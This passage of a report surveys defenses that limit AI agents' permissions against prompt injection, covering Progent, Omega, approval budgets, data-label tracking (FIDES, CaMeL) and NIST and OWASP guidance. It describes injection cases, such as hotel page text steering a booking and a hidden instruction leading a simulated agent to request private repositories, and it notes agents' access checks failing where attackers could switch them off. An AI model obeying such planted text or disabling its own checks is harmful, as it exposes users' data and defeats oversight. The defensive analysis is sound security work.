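Progent also partly answers the objection that policies are laborious to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls this problem unsolved, and a company could hardly write rules by hand for every request its staff might make. Progent can have a model write them, which removes most of the work but brings back some of the uncertainty the rules were supposed to remove. A company can reduce that uncertainty by writing a few permanent rules of its own, such as a ban on payments to new accounts. Progent applies these rules first, and the model cannot override them.

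Some attacks remain possible because they use only permitted calls. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a hotel, text on one hotel's web page can lead the model to choose that hotel over better ones, and the policy allows the booking. Progent also does not check the agent's written answers, so a hidden instruction could still make a summary misleading.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest, so a policy based on the Instagram attackers' requests might well have allowed those requests. A system that matches permissions to the task still needs to check whether the user is authorised to request that task.

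### Where the check runs

A policy check offers little protection if an attacker who takes over the agent can switch the check off. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system separates the two, so a buggy program cannot rewrite the rules that limit it. Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities.

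In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) use hardware to separate agents from the program that checks their actions. Their system, Omega, runs agents at the lowest of three privilege levels inside a virtual machine whose memory even the cloud provider cannot read. A program at a higher level checks every tool call and message against the policy and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering. They report that, on a benchmark for MCP, Omega stopped a range of attacks while the agents kept working, and that it ran about as fast as a system without the hardware protection.

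Omega requires particular AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, so it suits cloud companies more than someone running OpenClaw on a laptop. It also enforces whatever policy it is given. If the policy lets an agent delete a production database, Omega will protect the agent's memory and record the deletion, but it won't block it.

### Approval fatigue

If an agent can request wider permissions, someone has to decide whether to grant them, and people who receive many requests stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents' identities, compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one.

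The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. If 95% of the prompts were for reasonable actions, careful users would have approved about as many. A better test would include some harmful requests and count how many of them the users approved.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This makes it more realistic to expect users to read each request, although real work may be less predictable than the benchmark and produce more requests.

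Each request also has to give the user a reason to say no. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent should spend from a budget while it holds extra permissions, and that the owner should hear about it only when the budget runs short. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w measures how powerful one extra permission is: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions.

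In the simulation, an agent summarising public issues reads a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code. It asks for one private repository a minute. The first uses 3.5 units of the budget a minute, and by the eighth the total has reached 49.3. A ninth would exceed the budget, so the system refers that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories while the agent is summarising issues, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

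The system should write this request from its own records of the task and the permissions, because a fooled agent could invent a convincing excuse. Showing the agent the costs might also encourage it to ask for less. In another simulated task, fixing a build costs 93 units if the agent reads first and asks for write access only when it is ready, compared with 240 if it requests read and write access for 20 minutes at the start.

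This is a proposal with invented settings, and Parkinson and colleagues say that real agents may ignore the costs or save budget by leaving work unfinished. The simulated attacker also kept access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read a great deal of code, and only a separate rule stopped the agent from publishing it.

### Tracking where data came from

That rule depends on what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues label each permission by whether it exposes the agent to untrusted text, gives it sensitive data, or lets it send information out or change something. An agent may have at most two of the three in one session. This limit closely resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, but software enforces it.

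The labels stay with the session after the permissions expire, because the model may still have the private code in its context. In the simulation, the agent tries to open a public pull request while it can read the private repositories, and again after it has lost that access. The system blocks both attempts, regardless of the remaining budget.

Labelling whole sessions is crude because an agent that has read one public issue and one private file can't then write anything in public, even a spelling correction. Copying private code into a public project, which developers do legitimately, would need the owner's approval each time or a trusted step that removes anything sensitive.

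More precise systems label individual pieces of data. FIDES, which Shi and colleagues describe briefly, labels each piece by how confidential it is and how far to trust it, then tracks those labels through the agent's actions. If the agent combines a private file with a stranger's comment, the result must count as both private and untrusted. Software can then refuse to send it to a public address or to let it trigger a payment.

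Language models make this difficult because any word of the output may depend on any word of the input. Under cautious labelling, the online shop's agent therefore can no longer change Maria's address once it has read a stranger's review. The rule that David C relays has the same drawback.

CaMeL, which Shi and colleagues also discuss, avoids some of this by working out the steps from the user's request alone, so untrusted data cannot change them. If Maria asks for a summary of the reviews, a review can affect the wording of the summary but cannot add a step that changes an address. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. FIDES requires someone to label the data sources beforehand.

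Tasks like Alice's email are the hardest for these designs, because the user wants the agent to take instructions from a document. A system that never lets documents choose actions can't do the task, while one that makes an exception for Alice has to trust everything in her emails, including text she has pasted from elsewhere. As with Progent, false information can still do harm without triggering a forbidden action. For example, a fake review can make the summary misleading even when the system tracks every label correctly.

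These designs are hard to rank because their developers measure different things. Noyan reports how much exposure was removed, while Shi and colleagues report how many attacks were stopped. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. It recommends measuring attacks, wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users.

### What official guidance asks for, and what is binding

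NIST has done the most visible official US work on agent identity. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project aims to produce a practical guide for companies, tested with products already on the market. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

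*Back to the Future* draws on those comments. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. If an agent uses its owner's password instead, no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. NIST also warns against running an agent under a user's own account on a laptop, because the agent can then do anything the user can.

NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow scopes, in the form of tokens that are each valid for one service. It criticises permanent API keys because they work for anyone who obtains them, as METR's did for the thief. It also mentions DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a secret held by its rightful user, so that someone who copies only the token cannot use it. Where ordinary scopes are too broad, it points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission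 for a more specific action.

NIST admits that agents working for consumers are harder to identify. A bank cannot control which agent a customer uses, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Standards that would give such agents their own credentials are at an early stage.

In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. Booth (2026) continued the series on agents in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

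Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and its partner agencies also recommend a distinct identity and narrow privileges for every agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle for agents. It recommends that developers limit permissions to the current task, that organisations using agents require fresh authorisation for anything beyond it, and that cloud companies provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. OWASP's entry on excessive agency addresses the same problem.

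None of these documents binds a private company by itself. NIST's concept paper is a draft plan for a demonstration, and NIST's posts are advice. OWASP's list describes risks without setting legal requirements, and MCP's authorisation rules are optional. A customer can make any of these requirements binding by putting them in a contract. Breach notification laws, such as those under which Meta reported the Instagram attacks, are binding, but they apply only after someone's data has been exposed.
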